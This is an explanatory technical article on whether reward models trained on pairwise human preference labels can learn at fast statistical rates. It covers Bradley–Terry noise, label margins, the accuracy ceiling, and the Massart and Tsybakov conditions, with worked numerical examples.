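# Margin and low-noise conditions for human preference labels, and whether reward models can learn at fast rates

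## Preference labels, near ties and learning rates

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response, such as a chatbot's answer, a single numerical score. To train it, developers ask human annotators to read a prompt and two responses and mark the better one, then adjust the model until the marked responses tend to score higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a language model to produce responses with high scores, so errors in the reward model carry over into the language model's behaviour.

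Human choices are noisy, especially when the two responses are about equally good. Results in statistical learning theory show that the error of a learned rule can fall unusually fast as data accumulate, provided that few cases have close to a 50/50 chance of either label. Whether those results apply to reward models depends on how often annotators split nearly evenly and on how error is defined.

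### The Bradley–Terry model and its log loss

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual reward model as an existing language model with a small added linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number, the reward. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the response the annotator chose.

The preference probability of a pair, written η, is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first of the two responses. The most common kind of reward model rests on an assumption about η that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 in work on paired comparisons. Every response has a true reward, and η depends only on the reward gap Δ, the reward of the first response minus that of the second:

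η = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ))

A reward gap of 0 gives η = 0.5, a gap of 1 gives η ≈ 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives η ≈ 0.95. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the gaps and probabilities unchanged, so labels give information only about gaps. Rewards are measured in units of the noise in the choices. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which treats the Bradley–Terry model as standard in RLHF, writes the noise scale as a separate parameter. The larger this parameter is, the less a given difference in reward affects the labels.

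Training minimises the log loss, which for one labelled pair is

loss = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)),

where the two r's are the model's scores for the rejected and the chosen response. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's actual choice. Suppose the model scores the first response 0.85 above the second, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70. An annotator who picks the first response then contributes a loss of 0.36, and one who picks the second contributes 1.20. Over the whole population of annotators the average loss is lowest when the model's probability equals η. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general version: minimising the expected log loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between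 distributions, between the true preference probabilities and the model's. The log loss thus rewards a correct estimate of how strongly people prefer a response, as well as a correct guess at which one they prefer.

None of this shows that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences accurately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and calls the Bradley–Terry model a local approximation to a complex feedback process. Some datasets let annotators declare a tie, and *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) covers two models for such data, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models. When annotators have to choose, every label favours one response, however close the two are.

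### One label as a noisy draw

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the Bradley–Terry formula from one account of why the same pair can get different labels. They assume that each annotator judges a response by its true reward plus a personal bias, and always picks the response with the higher total. The label is therefore random only because it depends on who labels the pair. If the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly. If the difference follows a normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone model of 1927. Sun and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry formula can also be derived from a model in which the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random.

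On either account, a single label is one flip of a coin with bias η. The label margin is the coin's distance from fair, |η − 1/2|, which is 0 for a fair coin and 1/2 for a unanimous preference. A near tie is a pair with a small label margin. At a threshold of 0.1, for example, near ties are the pairs with η between 0.4 and 0.6, which under Bradley–Terry means a reward gap of at most about 0.41 in either direction.

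Three invented pairs illustrate the range:

| Pair | η | Label margin | Reward gap Δ | Labels against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.45 | 2.94 | 5% |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 30% |
| C | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 48% |

The literature also uses "margin" for other quantities. Pukdee and colleagues use it for the reward gap, which has no upper limit. The label margin, by contrast, levels off as that gap grows, from 0.45 at a gap of 3 to 0.50 at a gap of 6. For Llama 2, Meta included a margin term in the reward model's loss. This term subtracted a number from the score difference between the chosen and rejected responses, with a larger number for a stronger stated preference, so that the model had to separate those pairs further. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Such a term changes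 how the reward model is fitted but does not change η.

### The accuracy ceiling

Developers commonly test a reward model by checking its orderings against human labels that it has not seen. Even a perfect model fails part of this test. On a pair with preference probability η, a model that ranks the first response higher agrees with a fresh label with probability η, and a model that ranks the second higher agrees with probability 1 − η. The better of the two options agrees with probability 1/2 plus the label margin. The best possible accuracy over a whole set of pairs, the accuracy ceiling, is therefore

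accuracy ceiling = 1/2 + mean label margin.

For pairs A, B and C the mean label margin is (0.45 + 0.20 + 0.02)/3 ≈ 0.223, and the ceiling is 72.3%. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis prove the result behind this formula in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*. They show that no rule for ordering pairs can have an error below the average of the smaller of the two preference probabilities. The label-margin version is derived from their result for forced choices and is not a theorem in their paper.

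The ceiling depends on the pairs and the annotators, and more training labels do not raise it. It can be low even when annotators are careful. Sun and colleagues consider normally distributed rewards for the responses to a prompt, and report that about 67.5% of labels match the true order when the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 in units of annotator noise. Recomputing the integral gives 67.5% when the *gap* between two rewards has a standard deviation of 1. If two independent rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, their gap has a standard deviation of about 1.41, and the ceiling is about 72.5%. In both cases, more than a quarter of the labels contradict the true order even though every annotator follows the model exactly.

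Real panels give similar figures. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs with five raters per pair, reports an average agreement of 0.741 between a single rater and the panel. However, the panel's verdict includes that rater's own vote, so even five raters voting at random would average 0.69.

### Three measures of error

Because of the accuracy ceiling, raw accuracy is a poor measure of how much a reward model has left to learn. The excess pairwise error is the ceiling minus the model's expected accuracy on fresh human labels. When the model ranks a pair against the majority, its expected accuracy on that pair falls by the difference between η and 1 − η, which is twice the label margin. The excess pairwise error is therefore the average, over all pairs, of twice the label margin where the model disagrees with the majority and zero elsewhere. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*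 (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) uses the same quantity, called excess risk, for classifiers in general.

The misordering rate is the share of pairs that the model orders against the majority preference, with every pair weighted equally whatever its margin. Pukdee and colleagues measure accuracy this way, against the true scores rather than human labels, so a perfect model reaches 100%.

The error in the reward gap compares sizes: it is the average squared difference between the model's reward gap and the true one. On pairs A, B and C, three hypothetical models show how far the measures can part (the numbers follow from the definitions and the invented values of η):

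| Model | Accuracy | Excess pairwise error | Misordering rate | Mean squared error in the reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses pair C, with a gap of −0.08 | 71.0% | 1.3 points | 33.3% | 0.009 |
| Reverses pair A, with a gap of −2.94 | 42.3% | 30.0 points | 33.3% | 11.6 |
| Halves every gap | 72.3% | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |

The first two models have the same misordering rate, but the second loses more than twenty times as much accuracy because annotators are nearly unanimous on pair A and almost evenly split on pair C. The third model orders every pair correctly but has a far larger error in the reward gap than the first. Pukdee and colleagues point out that a model misorders a pair only when its error in the reward gap is at least as large as the gap itself. A tiny error can therefore reverse a near tie, while an error of nearly 3 doesn't change the order of pair A.

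Which measure matters depends on how the reward model is used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to preserve the order of the true rewards, since any increasing transformation of them picks the same best response. That is true when a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, but not for the usual RLHF objective, which maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If the reward model halves every gap between rewards, this has the same effect on that objective as doubling the weight of the penalty, and training produces a different language model.

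### Slow and fast rates

In statistics, a learning rate is how quickly an error shrinks as the number n of labelled pairs grows. (In neural-network training, the term means the size of an optimisation step, which is unrelated.) The slow rate is n^(−1/2), and a fast rate is anything faster. Halving the error takes 4 times the labels at n^(−1/2), about 2.8 times at n^(−2/3) and 2 times at 1/n. If a reward model has an excess pairwise error of 4 percentage points after 10,000 labels, reducing it to 1 point would take 160,000 labels at the slow rate, 80,000 at n^(−2/3) and 40,000 at 1/n. With an accuracy ceiling of 72.3%, that reduction would raise the measured accuracy from 68.3% to 71.3%.

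Whether a reward model learns at a fast rate depends on the error measure. If the squared error in the reward gap falls as 1/n, its square root falls only as n^(−1/2). Theorems about rates also usually give upper bounds, or the worst case over a family of problems, with constants that are unknown for real datasets. A method with the better rate can still have the larger error for a given number of labels.

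Near ties matter to the rate because it takes many labels to determine which response annotators prefer. If each pair were decided by a separate vote, pair C would need about 620 annotators to bring the standard error of the vote share down to its label margin of 0.02, while pair B would need about 5 to reach its own margin. A reward model shares information between pairs, so it does not have to decide each one separately, but a weak preference is still harder to detect than a strong one. A mistake on pair C adds very little to the excess pairwise error, but it adds as much to the misordering rate as a mistake on pair A.

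For classifiers, Audibert and Tsybakov prove fast rates for the excess risk under a condition that limits the share of cases close to a coin flip. Some of these rates are faster than 1/n when the preference probabilities are smooth enough. Luo and colleagues apply a similar condition to reward models and obtain a sharper bound on a related error, the reward lost by picking a response that isn't the best. Both results assume that near ties are rare, and only annotation data can show whether they are rare enough in human preferences for fast rates, and for which of these errors.

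## How the Massart and Tsybakov conditions produce fast rates

Statisticians have two standard ways to state that near ties are rare. The Massart condition excludes them. For some fixed h above 0, every pair must satisfy

|η − 1/2| ≥ h.

The Tsybakov condition allows near ties at every threshold but limits how many there are. It holds with exponent α if some constant C satisfies

share of pairs with 0 < |η − 1/2| ≤ t is at most C·t^α, for every t > 0.

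For example, if label margins are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/2, a fraction 2t of pairs has a margin of at most t, so C = 2 and α = 1. When α = 0, the condition excludes no distributions, and the Massart condition is the limiting case α = ∞.

Papers on these conditions use different scales. *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) measures the margin as |2η − 1|, which is twice the label margin, so its h of 0.2 is a label margin of 0.1 here. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses a parameter equal to α/(1 + α), so its value of 1/2 corresponds to α = 1.

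Both conditions limit how many pairs lie close to a coin flip. That number matters for the rate, and it can differ between datasets with the same average noise and the same accuracy ceiling. Massart and Nédélec discuss a case in which η takes only two values. If these are 0.25 and 0.75, a quarter of all labels go against the majority and the ceiling is 75%, yet their bound has the same order as for noise-free labels. Uniformly distributed margins also give a ceiling of 75%, but with α = 1 the guaranteed rate is slower.

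### From a small excess error to few misordered pairs

Here, a rule is anything that picks one response from each pair, such as the ordering a reward model produces. The best rule always picks the response that the majority prefers. We assume for now that no pair is exactly tied, so the best rule is unique.

Because the excess pairwise error E weights each misordered pair by twice its label margin, a rule can combine a small E with many misordered pairs only if those pairs have small margins. The noise condition limits how many such pairs exist. To turn this into a formula, pick any threshold t. Misordered pairs with a margin of at most t make up at most C·t^α of all pairs. Every other misordered pair costs at least 2t, so these make up at most E/(2t). Together,

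misordering rate ≤ C·t^α + E/(2t).

The bound is tightest, up to a constant, when t is proportional to E^(1/(1+α)), which makes the two terms similar in size:

misordering rate ≤ c·E^(α/(1+α)),

where c depends only on C and α. Under the Massart condition the bound is simply E/(2h).

If nothing limits near ties, a rule with an excess pairwise error of 1 percentage point may misorder every pair, since all of them could have a margin of 0.005. With uniformly distributed margins, the worst such rule reverses every pair with a margin below about 0.07, which is 14% of the pairs. Under the Massart condition with h = 0.1, it misorders at most 5%. If the excess error falls a hundredfold, to 0.01 points, the limit falls to 1.4% with uniform margins and 0.05% under the Massart condition, but stays at 100% without a condition.

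Some theorems directly assume the inequality between the misordering rate and E, which is called the Bernstein class condition. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, report that this assumption and the Tsybakov condition lead to the same worst-case rates, up to a logarithmic factor, when the labelled cases are a random sample. The rates can differ by more than this when the learner chooses which cases to label.

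### From few misordered pairs to a fast rate

Suppose a developer compares some rule with the best rule on n labelled pairs. Each pair scores +1 if only the rule disagrees with the label, −1 if only the best rule does, and 0 if both rules make the same choice. The average score is an estimate of E. Only pairs on which the two rules differ contribute to it, so the variance of a single score is at most the misordering rate, and the standard deviation of the average is at most

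√(misordering rate / n).

With 10,000 labels, the sampling error in comparing a rule with the best one is about 0.7 percentage points if the rule misorders half the pairs and 0.1 points if it misorders 1%. The comparison is therefore more accurate for rules close to the best one.

Empirical risk minimisation is the method of choosing, from a given class of rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest training labels. If the class contains the best rule, the chosen rule disagrees with no more labels than the best rule does. Its average score is therefore zero or negative, even though its expected score is E, so the sampling error must be at least E. How large the sampling error can be depends on the size of the class, because among many rules some will look good by luck. The usual measure of size is the VC dimension d, the largest number of pairs that the rules in the class can order in all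 2^d possible ways. For a class with VC dimension d, the largest sampling errors are of order √(misordering rate × d/n), apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term. It follows that

E ≤ c·√(E^(α/(1+α)) · d/n).

Squaring both sides and collecting the powers of E gives

E ≤ c·(d/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)).

The constant c differs from line to line.

| α | Permitted share of near ties when the threshold t halves | Misordering rate, at most of order | Rate for E | Increase in labels for a tenfold lower bound |
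|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| 1 | halves | E^(1/2) | n^(−2/3) | 32 times |
| 2 | falls to a quarter | E^(2/3) | n^(−3/4) | 22 times |
| ∞ (Massart) | zero below h | E | n^(−1) | 10 times |

Bradley–Terry data give α = 1 when reward gaps are spread smoothly around zero. The exponent is then 2/3, only a third of the way from 1/2 to 1.

The exponents in the table are minimax, meaning no method can guarantee a better rate for every distribution that satisfies the condition. For about twenty years, the best general upper bound, from Massart and Nédélec, exceeded the lower bound by a logarithmic factor. The preprint by Hanneke and colleagues gives a proof that removes this factor for sufficiently large n. Their method sorts cases into regions with similar noise levels and limits the errors in each region separately.

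The derivation also assumes that the class has a finite VC dimension. Audibert and Tsybakov review results for richer classes, whose complexity they describe by a number ρ between 0 and 1. For these classes the rate is n^(−(1+α)/(2+α+αρ)). With α = 1 and ρ = 1/2, the rate slows from n^(−0.67) to n^(−0.57).

### The Massart rate and where it starts

Under the Massart condition the error falls as d/(nh), but only once there are enough labels. The simplest case in which to see this is a finite class of N rules that includes the best one. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, limits the probability that the chosen rule has an excess error of ε or more to

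N·exp(−0.6·n·h·ε).

Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, gives N·exp(−n·ε²/2) instead. (Both bounds are direct applications of textbook inequalities to the argument above, and neither is a published theorem about preference data.) For a million rules, h = 0.1 and a 95% guarantee, they limit the excess pairwise error as follows:

| Labels | Bound using the variance | Bound ignoring the variance |
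|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 points | 18 points |
| 10,000 | 2.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 100,000 | 0.28 points | 1.8 points |

The fast bound is the larger of the two below about 2,300 labels.

In terms of the label margin h, Massart and Nédélec's upper bound for empirical risk minimisation is of order √(d/n) while n is below d/(4h²). For larger n, it is of order d/(nh), times a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of the smaller of √(d/n) and d/(nh), so this kind of change in rate is unavoidable. A very small h therefore makes no difference to the rate until the dataset is very large.

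For example, a reward model that is linear in 4,096 fixed features orders a pair by which side of a hyperplane the difference between the two feature vectors lies on, so its VC dimension d is 4,096. The fast rate would then begin at around 100,000 labels for h = 0.1 and around 2.6 million for h = 0.02, up to constants that the theorem does not specify. Developers usually train the whole network instead of one linear layer, and then d has no such simple value.

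Whether the logarithmic factor is needed depends on the class. Massart and Nédélec show that it is needed for half-spaces, the rules that divide cases by a hyperplane. Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke (2016), in *Localization of VC Classes*, explain why the VC dimension d doesn't determine whether a class needs the factor. It determines the slow rate √(d/n), but once margins have a lower limit, the error of empirical risk minimisation depends on how many ways a rule can differ slightly from the best one, which can vary between classes with the same d. Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke propose a complexity measure that counts only rules near the best one, and prove upper bounds and, under regularity conditions, lower bounds in terms of it.

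### Exact ties

An exact tie is a pair with η = 1/2. The Tsybakov condition as stated above, which is also Audibert and Tsybakov's version, uses "0 <" in the inequality to exclude exact ties, because either order of a tied pair agrees with half of all fresh labels and so no rule can lose accuracy on it. Hanneke and colleagues leave out the "0 <", so their version allows no exact ties, because the permitted share shrinks to 0 as t does.

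Audibert and Tsybakov include exact ties in the variance argument by comparing each rule with a version of the best rule that orders the ties in the same way. This removes the ties from that comparison, but empirical risk minimisation also compares candidate rules with one another. If two candidates order the ties differently, their training errors on those ties differ only by chance.

Exact ties can bring back the slow rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the pairs are exact ties and annotators are unanimous on the rest. The class contains the best rule and 1,000 others. Each of the others reverses its own random half of the ties, and all of them reverse the same small set of unanimous pairs, which makes up 1% of all pairs. With 10,000 labels, each of these rules matches about 100 fewer labels than the best rule on the unanimous pairs, but by chance one of them matches about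 160 more on the ties. Empirical risk minimisation then picks a rule with an excess pairwise error of 1 percentage point, although no pair has a margin strictly between 0 and 1/2. With four times as many labels, the largest chance gain on the ties falls from 1.6% of the labels to 0.8%, so the excess error it can offset shrinks only as n^(−1/2). For empirical risk minimisation, the safe condition is therefore one that excludes exact ties.

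Near-ties count in full under either version. If 10% of pairs have a label margin of 0.001, the condition with α = 1 needs a constant C of at least 100. The larger constant leaves the exponent unchanged but weakens the bound for any given number of labels. In annotation data, these pairs look the same as exact ties, because reducing the standard error of one pair's vote share to 0.001 takes 250,000 votes.

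### When the class does not contain the best rule

The derivation compares every rule with the best possible rule, which must be among the candidates. If it isn't, the learner must choose between imperfect rules, which can have nearly equal errors and still disagree on many pairs.

Even when the Massart condition holds, error relative to the best rule in a class can fall at the slow rate, because the variance of the difference between two rules' training errors may not shrink as their true errors approach each other. Suppose that every pair has a label margin of at least 0.2, and that the two best rules in the class each reverse a different tenth of the pairs, where the margin is exactly 0.2. Each rule then has an excess pairwise error of 4 points. The rules disagree on 20% of the pairs, so with 10,000 labels the difference between their training errors has a standard deviation of about 0.45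 points. If one rule were 0.1 points better than the other, it would take about 200,000 labels to reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 points. If it were 0.01 points better, reducing the standard deviation to that size would take 20 million.

The theorems of Massart and Nédélec and of Hanneke and colleagues assume that the class contains the best possible rule. Clémençon and colleagues, who study ranking, do not assume this, but their fast bound includes twice the excess error of the best rule in the class. If that rule is 4 points below the accuracy ceiling, the bound never falls below 8 points, however many labels there are. They note that any constant above 1 can replace the 2, though this makes the constant in the fast term larger. Their slow-rate bound includes that rule's excess error only once, so the fast bound is an improvement only when this error is small.

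A reward model can miss the best rule because it gives each response a single number, so its orderings cannot contain a cycle. If 60% of annotators prefer response A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, every reward model misorders at least one of the three pairs, and its excess error averaged over the three pairs is at least 6.7 percentage points. The Bradley–Terry model rules out such cycles, though a given network may still be unable to represent the true rewards.

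### Plug-in rules and rates faster than 1/n

Another way to order pairs is to estimate the probability that people prefer the first response, then pick that response if the estimate exceeds 1/2. Statisticians call this a plug-in rule. A reward model fit with the Bradley–Terry formula is one example.

As with errors in the reward gap, a plug-in rule misorders a pair only if its error in η is at least as large as the label margin. Suppose these errors are typically of size δ, and much larger ones are exponentially unlikely. Then most misordered pairs have margins of at most about δ. Pairs with margins that small make up a share of order δ^α of all pairs, and misordering one raises the probability of error on it by at most about 2δ. The excess pairwise error is therefore of order δ^(1+α).

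The remaining question is how fast δ falls. Audibert and Tsybakov study the case in which η is an unknown smooth function of k features. They measure smoothness by a number β, roughly the number of derivatives that the function has. They also require that the cases fill a region without thin spikes, with a density that has both an upper limit and a lower limit above zero. Then δ is of order n^(−β/(2β+k)), and the excess error is of order

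n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+k)).

For k = 10 features and β = 2, the margin condition with α = 1 doubles the exponent from 0.14 (at α = 0) to 0.29, but the rate is still slower than n^(−1/2). A fast rate needs αβ > k/2, so β must exceed 5 when α = 1. If the density may approach zero, the best possible rate becomes n^(−(1+α)β/((2+α)β+k)), and a fast rate at α = 1 needs β above 10. In high dimensions, rare near ties are therefore not enough for fast learning without a strong smoothness assumption. A correct model with a fixed number of parameters is much more favourable, because log-loss training can then reduce δ at the rate n^(−1/2).

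The rate is faster than 1/n only if β(α − 1) > k, which requires α > 1. Audibert and Tsybakov print the condition as αβ > k, which is too weak for their own formula. In their example, the cases fill a ball in k dimensions and η equals 1/2 minus a constant times the squared distance from the centre. This gives α = k/2 and allows any degree of smoothness, so for k = 3 the exponent approaches 1.25 as β grows. But η never rises above 1/2 in this example, and they prove that rates faster than 1/n are impossible if η crosses 1/2 inside the region that the cases fill.

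Preference data would normally violate that requirement, because swapping the two responses turns η into 1 − η. If the data include both orders of presentation and the pairs fill a connected region, η has to cross 1/2 somewhere in that region, unless a band of exact ties separates the two sides. This follows from the symmetry of pairs and is not a result in the paper.

If no pairs have a margin between 0 and some fixed limit (a hard gap), Audibert and Tsybakov obtain an error that falls exponentially in n for any positive degree of smoothness. This is consistent with the lower bound of order 1/n under the Massart condition, because that bound covers every distribution whose best rule is in the class, including those in which η jumps abruptly from one case to the next. When η is smooth, the labels of neighbouring cases help to determine each preference. But a smooth η can have a hard gap only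 if a region with no cases separates those with η above 1/2 from those with η below it. For preference data, this would mean that annotators never see two different responses of almost equal quality.

### Ranking from individually labelled items

Clémençon and colleagues obtain rates close to 1/n for ranking under a much weaker condition than a hard gap. In their setting, each item has its own label. For example, a judge marks documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the goal is a rule that ranks the relevant ones higher. The n labelled items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 labels yield 499,500 comparisons, which are not independent because each item appears in 999 of them.

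Write q for the probability that an item receives the good label. The condition concerns how q varies across items. For every item x, the average of 1/|q(x) − q(x′)|^(1−ε) over all other items x′ has to be finite, with a common upper limit. Clémençon and colleagues show that a bounded density for q is sufficient for this, whatever small ε > 0 one chooses. If the class of rules contains the best one, the excess ranking error is then at most of order

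(d·log n / n)^(1/(1+ε)).

With ε = 0.1, the exponent is 0.91. The constant in front grows as 1/ε, so shrinking ε toward zero does not give a 1/n bound. They prove a similar result for items with numerical scores and normally distributed noise.

A bounded density for q still allows many near ties. The share of pairs whose q values differ by at most t can be proportional to t, which corresponds to α = 1. If the pairs were independent, the guaranteed rate would be n^(−2/3). Averaging over each item's partners improves it. If a rule misorders 10% of the pairs, the score of a single random pair, as defined in the variance argument, has a variance of up to 0.1. If the misordered pairs are spread evenly over the items, an item's average score over all its partners is at most about 0.1 in size, so its variance is at most about 0.01. Squaring the misordering rate turns the E^(1/2) of the case α =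 1 into E, which is what a rate near 1/n requires. In the proof, Clémençon and colleagues split the estimated error into an average of n independent terms, one for each item, and a remainder of order only 1/n.

They point out that the same reasoning with separate, independent pairs would need a hard gap between all values of q. Human comparisons are closer to that case. When a new annotator judges each pair, the noise is specific to the comparison rather than the response, so a label on A against B doesn't determine the outcome of A against C, and n labels give n noisy outcomes instead of n²/2. Annotators could instead rate individual responses, so that each rating could be used in many comparisons. If each rating were the true reward plus independent normal noise, any one pair would still follow the Thurstone model, with as many near ties as in direct comparisons. Even then, the comparisons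 that matter in RLHF are between responses to the same prompt, and four responses form only six pairs.

### Noisy sorting and full rankings

A hard gap is easier to satisfy when the task is to order a fixed list of responses, with no need to generalise to new ones. Computer scientists study this problem as noisy sorting. Suppose that K responses have a true order, that each comparison agrees with it with probability at least 1/2 + h, and that m independent annotators vote on every pair. By Hoeffding's inequality the majority is wrong on a given pair with probability at most exp(−2mh²). Adding up over all pairs gives

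probability of any mistake in the ranking ≤ (K(K − 1)/2)·exp(−2mh²).

For 10 responses and h = 0.1, 400 votes on each of the 45 pairs limit this probability to 1.5%, and 800 votes limit it to 0.0005%. Doubling the labels reduces the bound about 3,000 times. (These figures, like the ones that follow, are elementary calculations and not results from a particular paper.)

Sorting the responses takes fewer labels than voting on every pair. Merge sort orders 100 items with at most 573 comparisons, against 4,950 pairs in total. With h = 0.1, about 470 votes per comparison are enough for a 95% chance that the whole order is correct, so sorting takes about 270,000 labels instead of 2.9 million. If each annotator ranks the whole list, each ranking supplies a vote on every pair. The bound above then holds with m equal to the number of complete rankings, because adding up the probabilities does not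 require the votes on different pairs to be independent. For the list of 10 responses, 400 complete rankings give the same guarantee as 18,000 separate comparisons.

Any fixed list without exact ties has some smallest label margin, so the exponential rate always applies eventually, but the smallest margin shrinks as the list grows. For 100 responses to keep a margin of at least 0.1 between neighbours under Bradley–Terry, their rewards would have to span at least 40 units, and an annotator would then choose the lowest-ranked response over the highest-ranked one with probability below 10^(−17). If the rewards stay within a fixed range, the typical distance between the closest two of K randomly drawn rewards falls as 1/K². A reward model has to order pairs of responses that did not exist when annotators labelled its training data, so the smallest margin on one list gives no lower limit on the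 margins of those pairs.

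## Where near ties come from in Bradley–Terry data

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a near tie is a pair with a small reward gap Δ, so the Tsybakov exponent α depends on how common small gaps are. The label margin equals (1/2)·tanh(|Δ|/2), which is close to |Δ|/4 when the gap is small. It is at most t exactly when

|Δ| ≤ log((1/2 + t)/(1/2 − t)).

The right-hand side is 0.405 for t = 0.1 and 0.040 for t = 0.01. For small t, the near ties are therefore the pairs whose gap lies within about 4t of zero, an interval of width 8t. If the reward gap has a density f that is continuous at zero, then

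share of pairs with label margin at most t ≈ 8·f(0)·t.

A positive density at zero gives α = 1. For a larger α, the density has to fall to zero at Δ = 0. If it falls in proportion to |Δ|, for example, α is 2. If the density grows without limit as the gap approaches zero, α is below 1. The Massart condition requires an empty interval around zero, from −0.405 to 0.405 for h = 0.1 and from −0.08 to 0.08 for h = 0.02. (These relations, like the calculations below that name no source, follow from the definitions and are not published theorems about preference data.)

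For the same reward gaps, any preference curve with a positive slope at zero gives the same α as Bradley–Terry, including the Thurstone curve. If people were much worse at detecting small differences, so that the label margin grew only as |Δ|³, the same gaps would give α = 1/3. If every annotator always picked the response with the higher true reward, labels would be unanimous for all pairs with a nonzero gap.

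### Two responses from the same model

Developers often obtain a pair by sampling the same language model twice on one prompt. Let g be the density of true rewards among the model's responses to that prompt. If the two draws are independent, the density of the reward gap at zero is

f(0) = ∫ g(r)² dr,

which is positive for every density g. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap's density is nowhere higher than at zero. However the rewards are distributed, then, no size of gap is more common than zero. As long as the integral is finite, the share of near ties is proportional to t for small t, so the Tsybakov condition holds with α = 1 and with no larger exponent. Averaging over prompts doesn't change this.

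Even a sharp division between good and bad responses does not prevent near ties. Suppose half of a model's answers to a coding question work and half fail, with mean rewards 5 units apart and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. Half of all pairs then contain two working or two failing answers, and 22% of all pairs have a label margin below 0.1.

The Massart condition fails for any reward distribution, continuous or not. If all rewards for a prompt lie within a range of 10 units, that range divides into 25 intervals of width 0.4. The probability that two independent responses fall into the same interval is lowest when all intervals are equally likely, and even then it is 1/25. At least 4% of pairs therefore differ in reward by at most 0.4, which gives them a label margin below 0.1.

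*Minimax Learning Rates for Bipartite Ranking and Plug-in Rules* (Clémençon and Robbiano, 2011) proves a similar limit for ranking items that each have their own label. Its noise condition requires that, for every item, the share of other items whose probability of receiving the good label is within t of that item's probability be at most C·t^α. The paper shows that α cannot exceed 1, because a larger value would make the density of these probabilities zero throughout their range. Ordinary classification allows a larger α because its noise condition only restricts how many cases have probabilities near 1/2, not how many have probabilities near one another. Accordingly, the paper obtains fast rates for plug-in ranking rules but none faster than 1/n.

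If the two responses come from different models, the density of the reward gap at zero is the integral of the product of the two models' reward densities. This integral is positive if the densities overlap, but it can be small. For normally distributed gaps with a standard deviation of 1, increasing the difference between the models' mean rewards from 0 to 3 reduces the share of pairs with a label margin below 0.1 from 31% to 0.4%. The margin exponent is still 1, though selecting pairs by their estimated gap can change it.

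### Sharper preferences

A normally distributed reward gap shows how little the exponent depends on the strength of preferences. In the table, the gap has mean zero, and its standard deviation is in Bradley–Terry units.

| Standard deviation of the gap | Accuracy ceiling | Label margin below 0.1 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 31% | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 2 | 77.8% | 16% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
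| 4 | 87.1% | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |

From the first row to the last, the accuracy ceiling rises by almost 20 points and near ties become four times rarer at each threshold. But within every row, dividing the threshold t by ten divides the share of near ties by about ten, which is what α = 1 means. For a standard deviation s, the share is about 3.2·t/s when t is small.

The smaller coefficient reduces the number of labels needed. With α = 1, the upper bound on the excess pairwise error of empirical risk minimisation is proportional to the cube root of this coefficient times (d/n)^(2/3). Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 4 lowers the bound by 37% for a given number of labels, or halves the number of labels needed for a given bound. Reducing the bound tenfold still takes about 32 times as many labels at either standard deviation.

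Bradley–Terry rewards are measured in units of annotator noise, so reward gaps grow when responses differ more in quality or when annotators judge them more consistently. Halving the noise doubles every gap. Taking the majority of three votes per pair has a similar effect because it replaces η with 3η² − 2η³, which multiplies small label margins by 1.5. None of these changes removes the density of gaps at zero.

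Larger gaps can also make learning harder. In experiments with synthetic data, Pukdee and colleagues multiplied the true scores by different constants. Large constants widened the gaps but reduced connectivity, their measure of how well the observed comparisons determine the score differences between all responses. Choosing comparisons to improve connectivity raised accuracy when the scores were widely spread, but could not compensate for the small gaps when the scores were close together.

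### Exact ties and near-duplicates

Independent samples from a language model can be identical, particularly when the prompt has a short answer. If the model gives the same answer word for word 60% of the time, at least 36% of pairs contain two identical answers. The reward gap in these pairs is exactly zero, so the distribution of gaps has a point mass at zero in addition to any density there. Audibert and Tsybakov's margin condition excludes such pairs, but they can still slow empirical risk minimisation if left in the training data.

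Removing identical texts leaves pairs of responses that differ only in wording. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published dataset of human comparisons. In one, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The average reward gap between the two responses across ten reward models is 0.0027, which would be a label margin of 0.0007. But the ten estimates have a standard deviation of 0.22, so a slight preference for one response is quite possible.

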